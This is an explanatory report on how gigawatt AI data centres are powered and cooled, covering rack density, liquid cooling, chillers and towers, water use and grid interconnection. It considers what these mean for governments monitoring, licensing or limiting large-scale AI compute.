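# Power, cooling and early energy contracts for gigawatt AI data centres, and what they mean for compute governance

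## What is a gigawatt AI data centre, and why would a regulator care about it?

A gigawatt AI data centre is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, with an electricity demand of about one gigawatt (GW), or a billion watts. A million American homes draw about as much. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the largest sites using satellite images and permits, counts several buildings as one data centre when they are close together (usually less than 10 km apart), share a hardware owner or an operator, and run chips specialised for AI. No site had reached a gigawatt in late 2025, but a few had a year later, all in the United States.

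Because these sites are so large, they interest people who study how governments might oversee AI. Compute governance means using control over, or knowledge of, computing hardware ("compute") to shape how people develop and use AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) sets out the general case for it, mostly in terms of chips. But chips need electricity, and they turn nearly all of it into heat that must be removed. A government that cannot inspect a company's software might still see the power lines and the cooling plant, and might already have some say over both.

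### Power, energy and computing capacity

Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity, and energy is the amount it uses over a period. A site that draws 1 GW for an hour uses one gigawatt-hour. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, it would use 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). Real sites use less, because figures in gigawatts usually describe capacity, the most a site can draw. Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance, so a site with 1 GW of capacity would use roughly 5.3 to 7 TWh a year.

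The chips use most of this electricity. The most common kind is the GPU (graphics processing unit), which was originally designed to draw images and does many simple calculations at once. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium do the same work. A server combines several such chips with ordinary processors, memory and networking. Servers sit in racks, which are cabinets a little over two metres tall, and rows of racks fill a hall. One or more halls make up a building, and several buildings with their cooling plant and electrical substation make up a campus. One widely used rack, Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, holds 72 GPUs and draws over 100 kilowatts (kW) on about half a square metre of floor, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A gigawatt could power at most 10,000 of these racks.

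In practice it feeds fewer, since cooling and electrical losses take a share. IT power is the electricity that servers and networking draw. Facility power is everything the site draws, including cooling and losses. The usual measure of the difference is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's energy over some period divided by the energy its IT equipment used. Peak PUE is the same ratio for maximum power, so that

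facility power = IT power × peak PUE.

A site with 1,000 MW (megawatts) of facility power and a peak PUE of 1.25 has 800 MW for its computers. Without better evidence, Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (companies such as Google and Amazon that run very large cloud data centres) and 1.4 for everyone else. Peak PUE tends to be somewhat higher than ordinary PUE because cooling systems use the most power on hot days. Google averaged a PUE of 1.09 across its data centres in 2025.

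Which sites count as gigawatt sites depends on whether we measure IT power or facility power. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, has an estimated 824 MW of IT power, but its facility power exceeds a gigawatt if its peak PUE is above about 1.21. Press reports and company announcements often give one number without specifying which measure it is.

IT power measures electricity, so computing capacity needs a separate unit. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number performed per second. Because sites use different chips, Epoch AI converts their capacity into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after Nvidia's H100 chip. It adds up the theoretical peak FLOP/s of all the AI chips at a site, at the 8-bit precision common in frontier training, and divides the total by the H100's peak of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A site with a million H100e could do about 2 × 10²¹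 operations a second if every chip ran at its limit.

Those operations go to training and inference. Training is how a model learns from data, and it is the most compute-intensive part of developing one. Inference is running a finished model to answer questions, write code or do other tasks, often in many copies at once. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The million-H100e site would finish that in about three days at its theoretical peak, and in a good deal longer in practice, since no training run keeps every chip fully busy. The same chips can do inference the next day. A site can also do both at once, or its operator can rent parts of it to different companies, so a regulator cannot tell from power capacity alone what the computers are for.

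### How it differs from a conventional data centre

Data centres that store files, host websites and run business software have existed for decades. Many of the rules that apply to AI data centres were written before such sites existed. AI data centres differ from the older kind in size and in other ways.

| | Conventional data centre | Gigawatt AI campus |
|---|---|---|
| Site power | Typically tens of megawatts | About 1,000 MW; plans exceed 2,000 MW |
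| Rack density | Commonly about 10 kW per rack | Over 100 kW per rack |
| Cooling | Fans and air conditioning | Liquid at the chips, large heat-rejection equipment outdoors |
| Steadiness of load | Changes gradually, as many unrelated tasks average out | Can swing widely within seconds during training |
| Time to build | No comparable measured series | 1 to 3.6 years from start of construction to 1 GW |

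Chips that work on one model have to exchange data constantly, so engineers pack them close together in racks. Air cannot carry heat away from such dense racks fast enough, so operators run liquid through metal plates on the chips.

An AI data centre's load differs from a conventional one's because of how training works. Thousands of chips calculate in step, pause to exchange results, and start again, so their power demand rises and falls together. In a conventional data centre, customers tend to be busy at different times, which evens out the total demand.

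The range of construction times in the table comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Its lower end, 12 months, was a projection from xAI's own schedule for its Colossus 2 site. Epoch AI measures from the first visible land clearing or construction until total facility power reaches 1 GW, which may be well before the campus is complete. Arrangements for power often begin before any work is visible on the site.

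An AI campus is also very expensive to leave idle. In Epoch AI's cost model, a campus costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion is for servers and networking and $12 billion is for land, buildings and utility works. A company with that much hardware on order will pay a lot to get electricity on time, so whoever controls the electricity has some bargaining power. The company also has a strong reason to find another supply.

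### The largest sites, operating and planned

In late November 2026 Epoch AI ranked these as the largest operating AI data centres it knew of:

| Site | Owner | Operating IT power | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI (earlier xAI) | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 H100e |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 H100e |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100e |
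| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 H100e |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 H100e |

The order at the top is uncertain. Earlier the same month, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 second at 946 MW. The 300 MW increase since then for Colossus 2 may be new equipment or a revised estimate. Epoch AI estimates that about 80% of its IT power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for Colossus 2 means a range of about 890 to 1,740 MW. It also estimates that its database covers only 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%, and the coverage leans towards the United States. A site missing from the database could therefore belong on the list, though the known Chinese sites are much smaller. Epoch AI's *AI data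 centers* puts Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

Sites under construction will be larger still. Epoch AI includes a planned data centre only once building has started and completion looks reasonably likely. The largest it lists is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, at 2,263 MW of IT power when complete in 2028, followed by New Carlisle (1,925 MW, 2028), OpenAI's Stargate site in New Mexico (1,750 MW, 2028), Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana (1,632 MW, 2028) and Colossus 2 (1,531 MW, 2027). These figures are for completed sites, so those for New Carlisle and Colossus 2 include capacity already operating.

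Dates like these can slip. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Fairwater Wisconsin to be fully operational by September 2027, but a year later it forecast the second quarter of 2028. It had also expected Prometheus to pass 1 GW of facility power in May 2026. Prometheus had 676 MW of IT power in late November 2026, so it would have reached 1 GW only with a peak PUE of almost 1.5, which is higher than Epoch AI usually assumes.

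Announcements deserve less weight than either category. Quartz (2026), citing the trade outlet Data Center Frontier, reported that OpenAI's whole Stargate programme had about 7 GW of planned capacity, towards a target of 10 GW. Such totals cover several sites, some of which may never be built at the stated size. For example, the developer Crusoe cut its plans for the Goodnight data centre in Texas from seven buildings to perhaps three or four.

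Growth has been fast even without counting the announcements. The record for IT power at a single site has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, starting from a Google site with about 80,000 H100 equivalents in August 2024. Computing capacity grows faster than power because newer chips do more calculations per watt.

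### How much electricity data centres use in total

The International Energy Agency (IEA) is an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics. Its report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives the latest full-year total for electricity use by all the world's data centres, AI and otherwise, which was 485 TWh in 2025. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* puts world electricity consumption that year at 28,600 TWh, so data centres used about 1.7% of it. A one-gigawatt site running at full power all year would account for 1.8% of the data-centre total.

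AI is the fastest-growing part of data centre electricity demand. Demand from AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025, compared with 17% for all data centres, as Enlit World reported from the IEA's figures. The agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, projects that all data centres will use 1,000 TWh in 2030, with AI-optimised facilities behind about three-quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. The IEA also tracked 93 purpose-built AI sites and found that their capacity had grown tenfold in two years, to 17 GW in September 2026. They would reach about 50 GW if everything planned there were completed. TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* gives the current capacity of all data centres as about 120 GW.

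The worldwide share is still small, but much of the AI portion is at a few dozen known sites. This concentration is more useful to a regulator than the total, because an authority that wanted to follow most large-scale AI computing could start with perhaps a hundred large sites. It would also need to account for sites missing from the list.

### Why computing hardware attracts regulators

Utility commissions and environmental agencies already deal with these sites because a new gigawatt of demand affects the grid, other customers' bills and local air. Compute governance focuses on the chips inside them. Sastry and colleagues argue that chips are easier to control than the other inputs to AI. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, while chips are physical objects that developers of the most capable models need in large numbers.

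According to the paper, four properties make compute a practical point of intervention. It is detectable, because large-scale AI takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres that use a lot of power. It is excludable, because particular users can be kept from getting AI chips, which is much harder to do with data or software. It is quantifiable, because people can easily measure, report and verify computing power. Its supply chain is also concentrated, with a small number of companies dominating chip design, fabrication and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the finest circuits.

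Power and cooling support these properties very unevenly. Detectability depends on them most directly, and is the only one that Sastry and colleagues define partly by power. A dense AI site has to release its heat into the outdoor air, usually through rows of chillers or cooling towers that satellites can photograph. But Amazon's standard data-centre building can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips without obvious cooling fans outside, and sites below 100 MW are generally harder to find.

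Power and cooling offer a rough way to quantify computing capacity without counting chips. In the table of operating sites, New Carlisle has about a quarter more IT power than Abilene but about a fifth less computing capacity, because the chips differ. An inspector who knew only the power would wrongly rank New Carlisle above Abilene in computing capacity.

Excludability is fundamentally a property of the chips. Electricity is somewhat similar, because a data centre can't run without power and a utility or permitting authority may be able to withhold it. But cutting the power stops every user of the site, including those nobody meant to exclude, and a developer who burns gas on site may not need the utility. Stargate Abilene, for example, was designed to start on its own gas generation and connect to the grid later.

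The fourth property, concentrated supply, hardly applies to electricity, which comes from many plants, fuels and companies. The IEA reports shortages of power equipment, as well as of memory chips and advanced chip packaging, but a long wait for transformers doesn't mean that only one or two companies sell them.

Sastry and colleagues also list several objections to compute governance as a whole. Oversight of computing can expose private or commercially sensitive information and concentrate power in the overseer. It may become less effective as better algorithms and chips allow the same results with less hardware, and some dangerous models, such as specialised military ones, may need little compute. The first safeguard they propose is to exclude small-scale computing from oversight. A rule that applied only to gigawatt sites would easily do this, but it would not cover the small dangerous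 models.

A regulator might use power and cooling for monitoring, licensing or constraint. Monitoring means finding out where large computing sites are, how much they can compute and, if possible, what they are doing, by observing them from outside or requiring operators to file reports. Licensing means requiring an authority's permission to build, connect or run a site, so that the authority can refuse or attach terms. Constraint means limiting how much a site can compute by capping, reducing or cutting off its electricity.

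These uses call for different evidence and different legal powers. An estimate within a factor of 1.4 is good enough for detecting a major new site but a poor basis for enforcing a limit on computing. Licensing depends less on measurement than on what the law lets an agency consider. For example, an official who can refuse an air permit for a gas turbine may have no authority to ask what the computers it powers will train.

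## How is the heat removed?

Nearly all of a data centre's electricity ends up as heat, so a site drawing a gigawatt has to release about a gigawatt of heat. If the cooling falls behind, the chips slow down to avoid damage (thermal throttling), and if it fails, they soon shut down. The cooling plant can therefore limit computing just as a power line can.

### Why the chips sit so close together

Operators could avoid much of the cooling problem by spreading the chips out. NVIDIA's *Planning a Data Center Deployment* says that operators of air-cooled halls with limited cooling capacity can put fewer servers in each rack, which takes more floor space. But distance makes fast links between chips harder to build, and the largest models depend on those links because they don't fit on one chip.

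The 72 GPUs in a GB200 NVL72 rack exchange data through a backplane of passive copper cable, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware* guide. Passive cables have no amplifiers and draw no power, but signals this fast fade in copper within a few metres. Longer links generally need optical equipment, which costs more and draws power. NVIDIA says the rack's successor, the Vera Rubin NVL72, has a total bandwidth of 260 terabytes a second between GPUs inside the rack and 28.8 terabytes a second for the network that leaves it. NVIDIA's *White Space Infrastructure* says racks also need to be near each other because the network cables between them have length limits.

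As a result, rack density, the power that one rack draws, has risen steeply. The table below uses the H100 and B300 editions of NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* and documents from Supermicro, Lenovo and GIGABYTE, which all build racks around NVIDIA's chips. The highest figure comes from GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, and the 227 kW figure comes from NVIDIA's guide to managing power across a site.

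| Rack | GPUs | Cooling | Rack power | Maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX H100 servers | 32 | Air | Over 40 kW | NVIDIA |
| DGX B300 servers | 32 | Air | About 56 kW | NVIDIA |
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | Liquid and air | About 120 kW | NVIDIA |
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | Liquid and air | 125–135 kW | Supermicro |
| GB300 NVL72 | 72 | Liquid and air | 136 kW | Lenovo |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Liquid | 227 kW | NVIDIA |
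| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Liquid | Up to 240 kW | GIGABYTE |

The last two rows describe the Vera Rubin generation, whose specifications NVIDIA still marked as preliminary in June 2026. NVIDIA also sells Rubin chips in more conventional eight-GPU servers. A rack of eight such servers draws about 225 kW, according to the Rubin edition of the *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*.

These are mostly planning figures. NVIDIA's 227 kW is a "thermal design power", which engineers use to size the cooling and wiring. A rack may draw much less in ordinary use. Google and Amazon design racks for their own chips, so these figures don't apply to their racks.

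Rack power density will probably keep rising. In 2025 NVIDIA showed a mock-up of a rack called Kyber that would draw up to 600 kW and ship in the second half of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure*. The mock-up needed a second cabinet beside it for power and cooling, according to Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputers. NVIDIA presented Kyber again in 2026 as a rack of 144 GPUs, The Decoder reported, and the 600 kW figure may not apply to the version that ships. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, already discusses designs for racks above 400 kW.

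### The limit of air cooling

One equation covers both air and liquid cooling:

heat removed per second = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise

Mass flow is the number of kilograms of coolant flowing through per second. Specific heat is the energy needed to warm one kilogram of coolant by one degree Celsius, about 1,005 joules for air and 4,186 joules for water. *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (Abera and Chen, 2026) uses the same equation to model air-cooled racks, writing mass flow as air density times volume flow.

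Suppose that a rack produces 120 kW of heat and that the coolant warms by 15 °C on its way through. With air, the mass flow has to be

120,000 ÷ (1,005 × 15) ≈ 8.0 kilograms a second.

A cubic metre of air weighs about 1.2 kilograms, so the rack needs about 6.6 cubic metres of air every second. With water, the mass flow is

120,000 ÷ (4,186 × 15) ≈ 1.9 kilograms a second,

which is about 1.9 litres. The rack needs roughly 3,500 times as much air as water by volume.

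The equation gives a similar result for a real server, NVIDIA's air-cooled DGX B300. NVIDIA lists it at 14.5 kW, with fans that move 1,500 cubic feet of air a minute (0.71 cubic metres a second) at 70% of their control range. These figures give a temperature rise of about 17 °C.

Air cooling gets harder as rack power rises, though the equation sets no sharp limit. The GB200 rack is 60 centimetres wide and a little over 2.2 metres tall. At 6.6 cubic metres a second, air would have to cross the entire front at about 5 metres a second, and faster wherever trays and cables narrow its path. A 227 kW rack would need almost twice that speed. Fan power rises roughly with the cube of the airflow, so doubling the flow through the same rack takes about eight times as much power.

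Letting the air get hotter reduces the flow needed, and a 30 °C rise would halve it. But air entering at 30 °C, the highest inlet temperature NVIDIA allows for the DGX B300, would then leave at 60 °C, and the components near the exhaust would be hard to cool.

Most air-cooled halls operate well below these extremes. NVIDIA says the practical maximum is two DGX H100 servers per rack, or about 20 kW, though three or four may fit in halls with unusually high power and cooling density. The B300 rack has a higher load, at 56 kW.

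A data centre without liquid cooling can still run modern AI chips. An operator could install 72 B300 GPUs in nine air-cooled servers, which would fill two and a quarter racks instead of one liquid-cooled rack, but only the eight GPUs within each server would share the fastest links. A rule that applied only to liquid-cooled halls would not cover this arrangement.

### From the chip to the outdoor air

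In a liquid-cooled rack, heat from the chip passes first into a cold plate, a metal block pressed against the chip. Liquid flows through narrow channels inside the plate and carries the heat away. Pipes called manifolds run up and down the rack, supplying cool liquid to the plates and collecting the warmed liquid.

In the GB200 rack, the cold plates cool the GPUs and CPUs, while fans cool networking, storage and other parts. Lenovo lists the GB300's heat load as 118 kW cooled by liquid and 18 kW by air. The air-cooled share is more than the roughly 10 kW that a whole conventional rack draws, so these halls still need substantial air conditioning. The compute and switch trays of the Vera Rubin rack have no fans, and liquid removes all the heat.

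The warm liquid goes from the rack to a coolant distribution unit (CDU), which contains pumps and a heat exchanger. In the exchanger, heat passes through thin metal plates from the rack's liquid to the building's water without the two mixing. This separation keeps dirt out of the narrow channels in the cold plates and limits how much liquid can leak onto the electronics. Supermicro offers a 250 kW unit that fits inside one rack and a 1.3 MW unit that stands in a row and can serve nine or ten GB200 racks.

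The facility water loop then carries the heat from the CDUs to equipment outdoors. This loop may have less capacity than the rack ratings suggest, because NVIDIA advises operators to size the cooling at each rack for the GPUs' highest power setting, but the facility loop for a lower, more efficient one. Software then moves the power allowance between racks to keep the total within limits. At a site built this way, the operator can't run every rack at maximum power for long, even with enough electricity, because the shared loop couldn't remove the heat.

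Water loops also respond slowly. A training job can change its power draw within seconds, while pumps, pipes and outdoor fans take much longer to adjust. In *From Grid to Chip*, Song, Kong and colleagues (2026) warn that this delay can limit the chips' performance, especially when the software that schedules computing jobs works independently of the cooling controls.

### Direct-to-chip, rear-door and immersion cooling

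Direct-to-chip cooling, described above, runs liquid through cold plates on the chips. NVIDIA uses it for all its 72-GPU racks. It removes heat directly from the hottest parts, and technicians can still pull out and repair a tray much as in an ordinary rack.

A rear-door heat exchanger is simpler to add to an existing hall. It replaces the rack's back door with something like a car radiator, full of cool water. The server fans push hot air through it, and the air comes out cool enough to return to the room. NVIDIA offered a rear-door design for the DGX-2, a much older system. The servers need no changes, but air still has to carry all the heat from the chips to the door, so the limits on airflow inside the rack remain.

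Immersion cooling replaces air with a tank of liquid that doesn't conduct electricity, in which whole servers are submerged. In single-phase systems, pumps circulate the liquid, which never boils. In two-phase systems, the liquid boils on the chip surfaces and condenses on a cold coil above. In both, the liquid collects heat from every component. Maintenance is harder because someone has to lift and drain a server before working on it, and every cable, seal and connector has to tolerate the fluid. NVIDIA builds its densest racks with direct-to-chip cooling, which gives companies that want those racks another reason to choose it over immersion.

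For buildings with no facility water loop, Supermicro sells liquid-to-air units with capacities of 180 or 240 kW. Liquid still takes the heat from the chips, but the unit releases it into the air of the hall, and the building's air conditioning has to remove it. This lets an operator put a few dense racks in an older building, but at the scale of a campus it would bring back the airflow problem.

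### Chillers, dry coolers and cooling towers

Whatever the indoor cooling method, the heat has to reach the outdoor air. The equipment that releases it there largely determines how much electricity and water the cooling uses.

An air-cooled chiller works like a large refrigerator. Refrigerant absorbs heat from the building's water, a compressor raises the refrigerant's temperature, and fans blow outdoor air across the hot refrigerant coils to remove the heat. The chiller can therefore make water colder than the air outside. Stargate Abilene uses rows of these chillers, each with 24 fans, according to Epoch AI.

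Chillers use little water but a lot of electricity. If a chiller moved five units of heat for every unit of electricity it used, a site with 800 MW of IT power would need 160 MW for its chillers, and the outdoor fans would have to remove that 160 MW as heat as well. If the facility drew 1,000 MW in total, its chillers would use 16% of its power. This is consistent with Song and colleagues, who report that cooling can use as much as 10–20% of a data centre's power.

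Some sources give much higher figures for cooling's share of a data centre's electricity use. Abera and Chen cite up to 40–50% for AI data centres, and NVIDIA, which sells liquid-cooled systems, says cooling has historically taken up to 40%. A 40% share would imply a PUE of at least 1.67, well above the peak values of 1.2 to 1.4 that Epoch AI assumes. These figures may describe older or inefficient buildings, but they are a poor guide to a new gigawatt campus.

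A dry cooler is a large radiator with warm water inside the tubes and fans that blow outdoor air across them. It has no compressor, so it uses much less electricity than a chiller, and it evaporates no water. But it can't cool the water below the temperature of the outdoor air, and in practice the water stays several degrees warmer.

In a cooling tower, warm water trickles down through a stream of air, and the part that evaporates cools the rest. In dry weather, a tower can cool water below the air temperature using only fans and pumps. One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. A permit lists their flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, or about 9,100 litres a second. Epoch AI estimates that this provides about 210 MW of cooling capacity. The water must cool by about 5.5 °C on each pass to remove that much heat, according to the heat equation.

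Most of that water circulates again. Evaporating a litre takes about 2.4 million joules. If evaporation did all the cooling at full capacity, the Omaha towers would lose about 90 litres a second, or about 1% of the flow. On the same assumption, a site that rejects a gigawatt of heat would lose about 36 million litres a day, or roughly 14 Olympic swimming pools. Actual use depends on the weather and the site's load. Towers lose some heat by warming the air, which reduces evaporation, but operators also have to drain and replace some water to keep minerals from building up.

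Engineers measure this with water usage effectiveness (WUE), the ratio of water use to IT energy. Evaporation alone uses about 1.5 litres of water per kilowatt-hour of heat removed. The chiller in the example above would use 0.2 kilowatt-hours of electricity to remove the same heat. An operator who replaces it with a tower therefore uses 7.5 litres of water for every kilowatt-hour of electricity saved, and somewhat more after allowing for the tower's own fans and pumps. This may not be worthwhile in a desert, but it may be at a site with plenty of water and a tight grid connection. A full comparison would also count the water that power plants use to generate the extra electricity for the chillers.

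Public data rarely allows that comparison. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), Adam Wierman of Caltech said that operators had not yet widely adopted WUE. Participants also noted that data centres publicly report little about their water and electricity use.

### What warmer coolant changes

Chips run hot enough that the liquid cooling them doesn't have to be cold. NVIDIA designed the Vera Rubin rack for liquid that enters at 45 °C. If it warms by 15 °C, as in the earlier example, it leaves at 60 °C, far hotter than the outdoor air almost anywhere. A dry cooler can then cool the liquid for much or all of the year.

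The outdoor air must still be somewhat cooler than 45 °C, because both the CDU and the dry cooler need a temperature difference to move heat. According to NVIDIA's guide, a site in Ireland may need some extra cooling only during the hottest part of the year, while one in Arizona may need it for much of the year and chillers in the hottest conditions. The Arizona operator must buy and connect those chillers even if they run for only a few weeks. NVIDIA's design also keeps a separate, colder loop for air-cooled support equipment, so a site may need some chillers even in a mild climate.

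Running the chillers less leaves more power for computing. If warmer coolant lowered the peak PUE of a 1,000 MW site from 1.25 to 1.15, its IT power would rise from 800 MW to about 870 MW. The additional 70 MW could run about 300 Vera Rubin racks, or some 22,000 GPUs, with no change to the grid connection. NVIDIA claims up to 40% more GPUs within the same site power, but that figure combines warm coolant with software that shares power between racks and runs GPUs below their maximum power.

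A limit on facility power would therefore allow more computing as cooling improved, even without better chips. The US Department of Energy's COOLERCHIPS programme funds 15 teams that aim to cut the energy needed for cooling by about 90%, according to the National Academies.

A campus without chillers still has to release its heat. If outdoor air warmed by 15 °C as it passed through the dry coolers, removing a gigawatt of heat would take about 55,000 cubic metres of air a second. The campus therefore needs large banks of outdoor fans, which satellites can photograph. Dry coolers may even take up more space than chillers, because the temperature difference between their coils and the air is smaller.

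### Is any cooling part scarce enough to control?

If liquid removed all the heat from a campus with 800 MW of IT power, the site would need more than 600 of Supermicro's 1.3 MW coolant distribution units, before spares. It would also need cold plates for every chip, thousands of connections between racks and pipes, and outdoor equipment for the full heat load. Late delivery of any of these could delay a building.

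Independent figures for how long cooling parts take to arrive are hard to find, and manufacturers have a commercial interest in the figures they give. Song and colleagues attribute many current bottlenecks to the grid, including long connection queues and limited capacity. Citing the IEA, they also report that average lead times for power cables and large transformers about doubled between 2021 and 2024. The shortages the IEA reports are in power equipment and chips. This suggests that cooling delays fewer projects than grid connections and electrical equipment do, but without comparable figures for chillers, CDUs and cold plates, nobody can say with confidence which cooling part is scarcest.

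A government could use a scarce part as a point of control only if few suppliers made it and buyers had no good substitute. Cooling equipment doesn't seem to meet either condition. NVIDIA says that more than 80 partners support the rack design behind Vera Rubin, though not all of them make cooling parts. Epoch AI found specifications for hundreds of cooling products when it built its model of outdoor equipment. Hospitals, factories and office buildings also use chillers and cooling towers, so restricting their sale would affect many buyers outside AI.

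Developers can also substitute one type of cooling for another fairly easily. A developer who couldn't get dry coolers could use chillers or towers, which would need more electricity or water. One who couldn't get CDUs could buy air-cooled servers and accept slower links between chips. A specialised part, such as a cold plate made for one GPU, has fewer substitutes. But NVIDIA sets the requirements for that part and sells the GPU, so a government able to direct NVIDIA could control the GPUs directly.

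Water supply is more concentrated, because a town usually has only one water utility. Song and colleagues report that in 2026 Detroit's city council approved a resolution against unrestricted water use by data centres, and that a nearby utility authority suspended the supply to one data centre for 12 months. Such a suspension could stop most of the computing at a site that depends on cooling towers. It would affect a site with dry coolers much less, because that site needs cooling water mainly to fill its pipes once.

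## Where does a gigawatt of electricity come from?

Electricity has fewer substitutes than cooling equipment, because every design needs the full gigawatt. The equipment that delivers it can take longer to arrive than the campus takes to build.

### From the power plant to the chip

A site on the grid takes power from many plants at once. Their generators produce alternating current (AC), which reverses direction many times a second, and transformers raise its voltage for transmission. Power is voltage multiplied by current, so a higher voltage delivers the same power with less current. This wastes much less energy, because the heat lost in a wire rises with the square of the current. At 345,000 volts, a common voltage for American transmission lines, a gigawatt needs about 1,700 amperes in each of the line's three conductors.

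The campus substation brings the voltage down again. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi, 2026) describes a design that goes from 345,000 to 13,200 volts, using transformers that can each carry roughly 300 MW. A gigawatt campus would need four of them, and a fifth to stay at full load if one failed. Smaller transformers near each building then reduce the voltage to a few hundred volts.

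The current reaches the racks through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries and electronics take over almost instantly if the outside supply fails. The batteries usually last minutes, long enough for diesel or gas generators to start. The US Department of Energy estimates that the country has more than 35 GW of unused backup generation, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*. Most of it could not replace the grid for long, because air permits usually limit how many hours a year a diesel generator may run.

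Inside a conventional rack, power supplies convert AC to direct current (DC), which flows one way, at 48 volts. Converters beside each chip reduce that to less than one volt. Delivering so much power at 48 volts requires a very large current. Song and colleagues point out that a 1 MW rack would need about 20,000 amperes. That is twelve times the current in each conductor of the line that feeds the whole campus. Even a 227 kW Vera Rubin rack would need about 4,700 amperes.

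Designers are therefore moving to 800-volt DC, which would cut the current of a 1 MW rack to 1,250 amperes. It needs 45% less copper than the usual 415-volt AC, according to NVIDIA figures cited by Song and colleagues. Converting to DC once for a whole building also removes several conversion stages, each of which wastes some energy. The operator can then run more chips on the same grid connection, as with better cooling.

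DC is harder to switch off safely than AC. AC falls to zero twice in every cycle, which helps a circuit breaker put out the electric arc between its opening contacts. DC does not fall to zero on its own, so the building needs more careful protection against faults.

### How a site joins the grid

Interconnection is the process of studying, approving and building a large user's or power plant's connection to the grid. Much of the current American debate about it concerns PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, DC. Its territory includes northern Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centres. The table lists the steps, with durations from Ghosh and colleagues, Song and colleagues, and PJM.

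| Step | What happens | Who can delay it | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The developer states the site's size, location and schedule | The developer, if data is missing; the grid operator, if the queue is long | Varies with the queue |
| Studies | Engineers model whether the network can serve the new load | Grid operator and local utility | 12 months under PJM's proposal, about half the present time |
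| Upgrades | The utility designs reinforcements and orders equipment | Manufacturers | 36–52 months for main transformers; 12–57 for high-voltage breakers |
| Construction | The utility builds lines and substations while the developer builds the campus | Utility, landowners and permitting authorities | 5–10 years for grid works; 18–36 months for a data centre |
| Energisation | Both sides test their equipment and the utility turns on the supply | Utility and developer | No typical figure |

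The steps overlap, so adding up the rows would overstate the total wait. Ghosh and colleagues put the whole wait for a grid connection at 48–60 months. The wait varies widely by place, and Song and colleagues list the time from planning to connection as 10 years in Amsterdam and Tokyo, 7 in Virginia, 5 in Atlanta and 2.5 in Dallas. These figures cover data centres in general, and a gigawatt campus might wait longer. Still, a developer who chose Dallas over Virginia could save more than four years, while PJM's proposed reform of its studies would save about one. Grid operators in Alberta, Denmark and the Netherlands have stopped taking new applications.

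Some of the delay comes from the queue itself. Operators traditionally served requests in order of arrival, which encouraged developers to apply early for sites they might never build. Several operators now give priority to projects that are ready. Each withdrawal also changes expected power flows and may force engineers to repeat studies for the remaining projects. Studying requests in batches reduces this repetition.

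PJM wants to go further. In November 2026 it asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, to approve a single one-year review of new loads and new power plants together, as Howland (2026) reported in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. The plan would replace three full studies of a project's effects on the grid with two rounds of screening and one full study, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. PJM expects to open the first application window in late November 2027. If FERC approves the plan and PJM keeps to its schedule, the first results would arrive around the end of 2028, and any upgrades would take more time after that.

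Faster studies don't shorten the wait for transformers. A utility can order them before its engineers finish the studies, but it then risks buying equipment that doesn't suit the final design. Song and colleagues describe data centres that developers completed before the grid could serve them.

### Connecting early in exchange for cuts

Grid operators usually check whether the network could carry a site's maximum demand during the year's hour of highest demand. This makes the grid look full even if it has room at nearly all other hours. Song and colleagues cite an analysis that found room for 76 GW of new load in the United States, about 10% of the country's peak demand, if the new users accepted a curtailment rate of 0.25%. Curtailment means that a customer uses less power because the grid operator orders it or the two have agreed to it.

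"Connect-and-manage" uses that spare room. The site connects before the utility has built the upgrades, and the grid operator may cut the site's supply when the grid is short of capacity. *Grid Integration of Gigawatt-Scale AI Data Centers under Connect-and-Manage* (Lu and Xu, 2026) simulated this for a gigawatt-scale campus, using a standard test grid and Australian market data. Every 15 minutes the campus requested power, and the operator granted all or part of the request. Software that learned to anticipate the cuts reduced curtailment from 9.1% to 2.8%.

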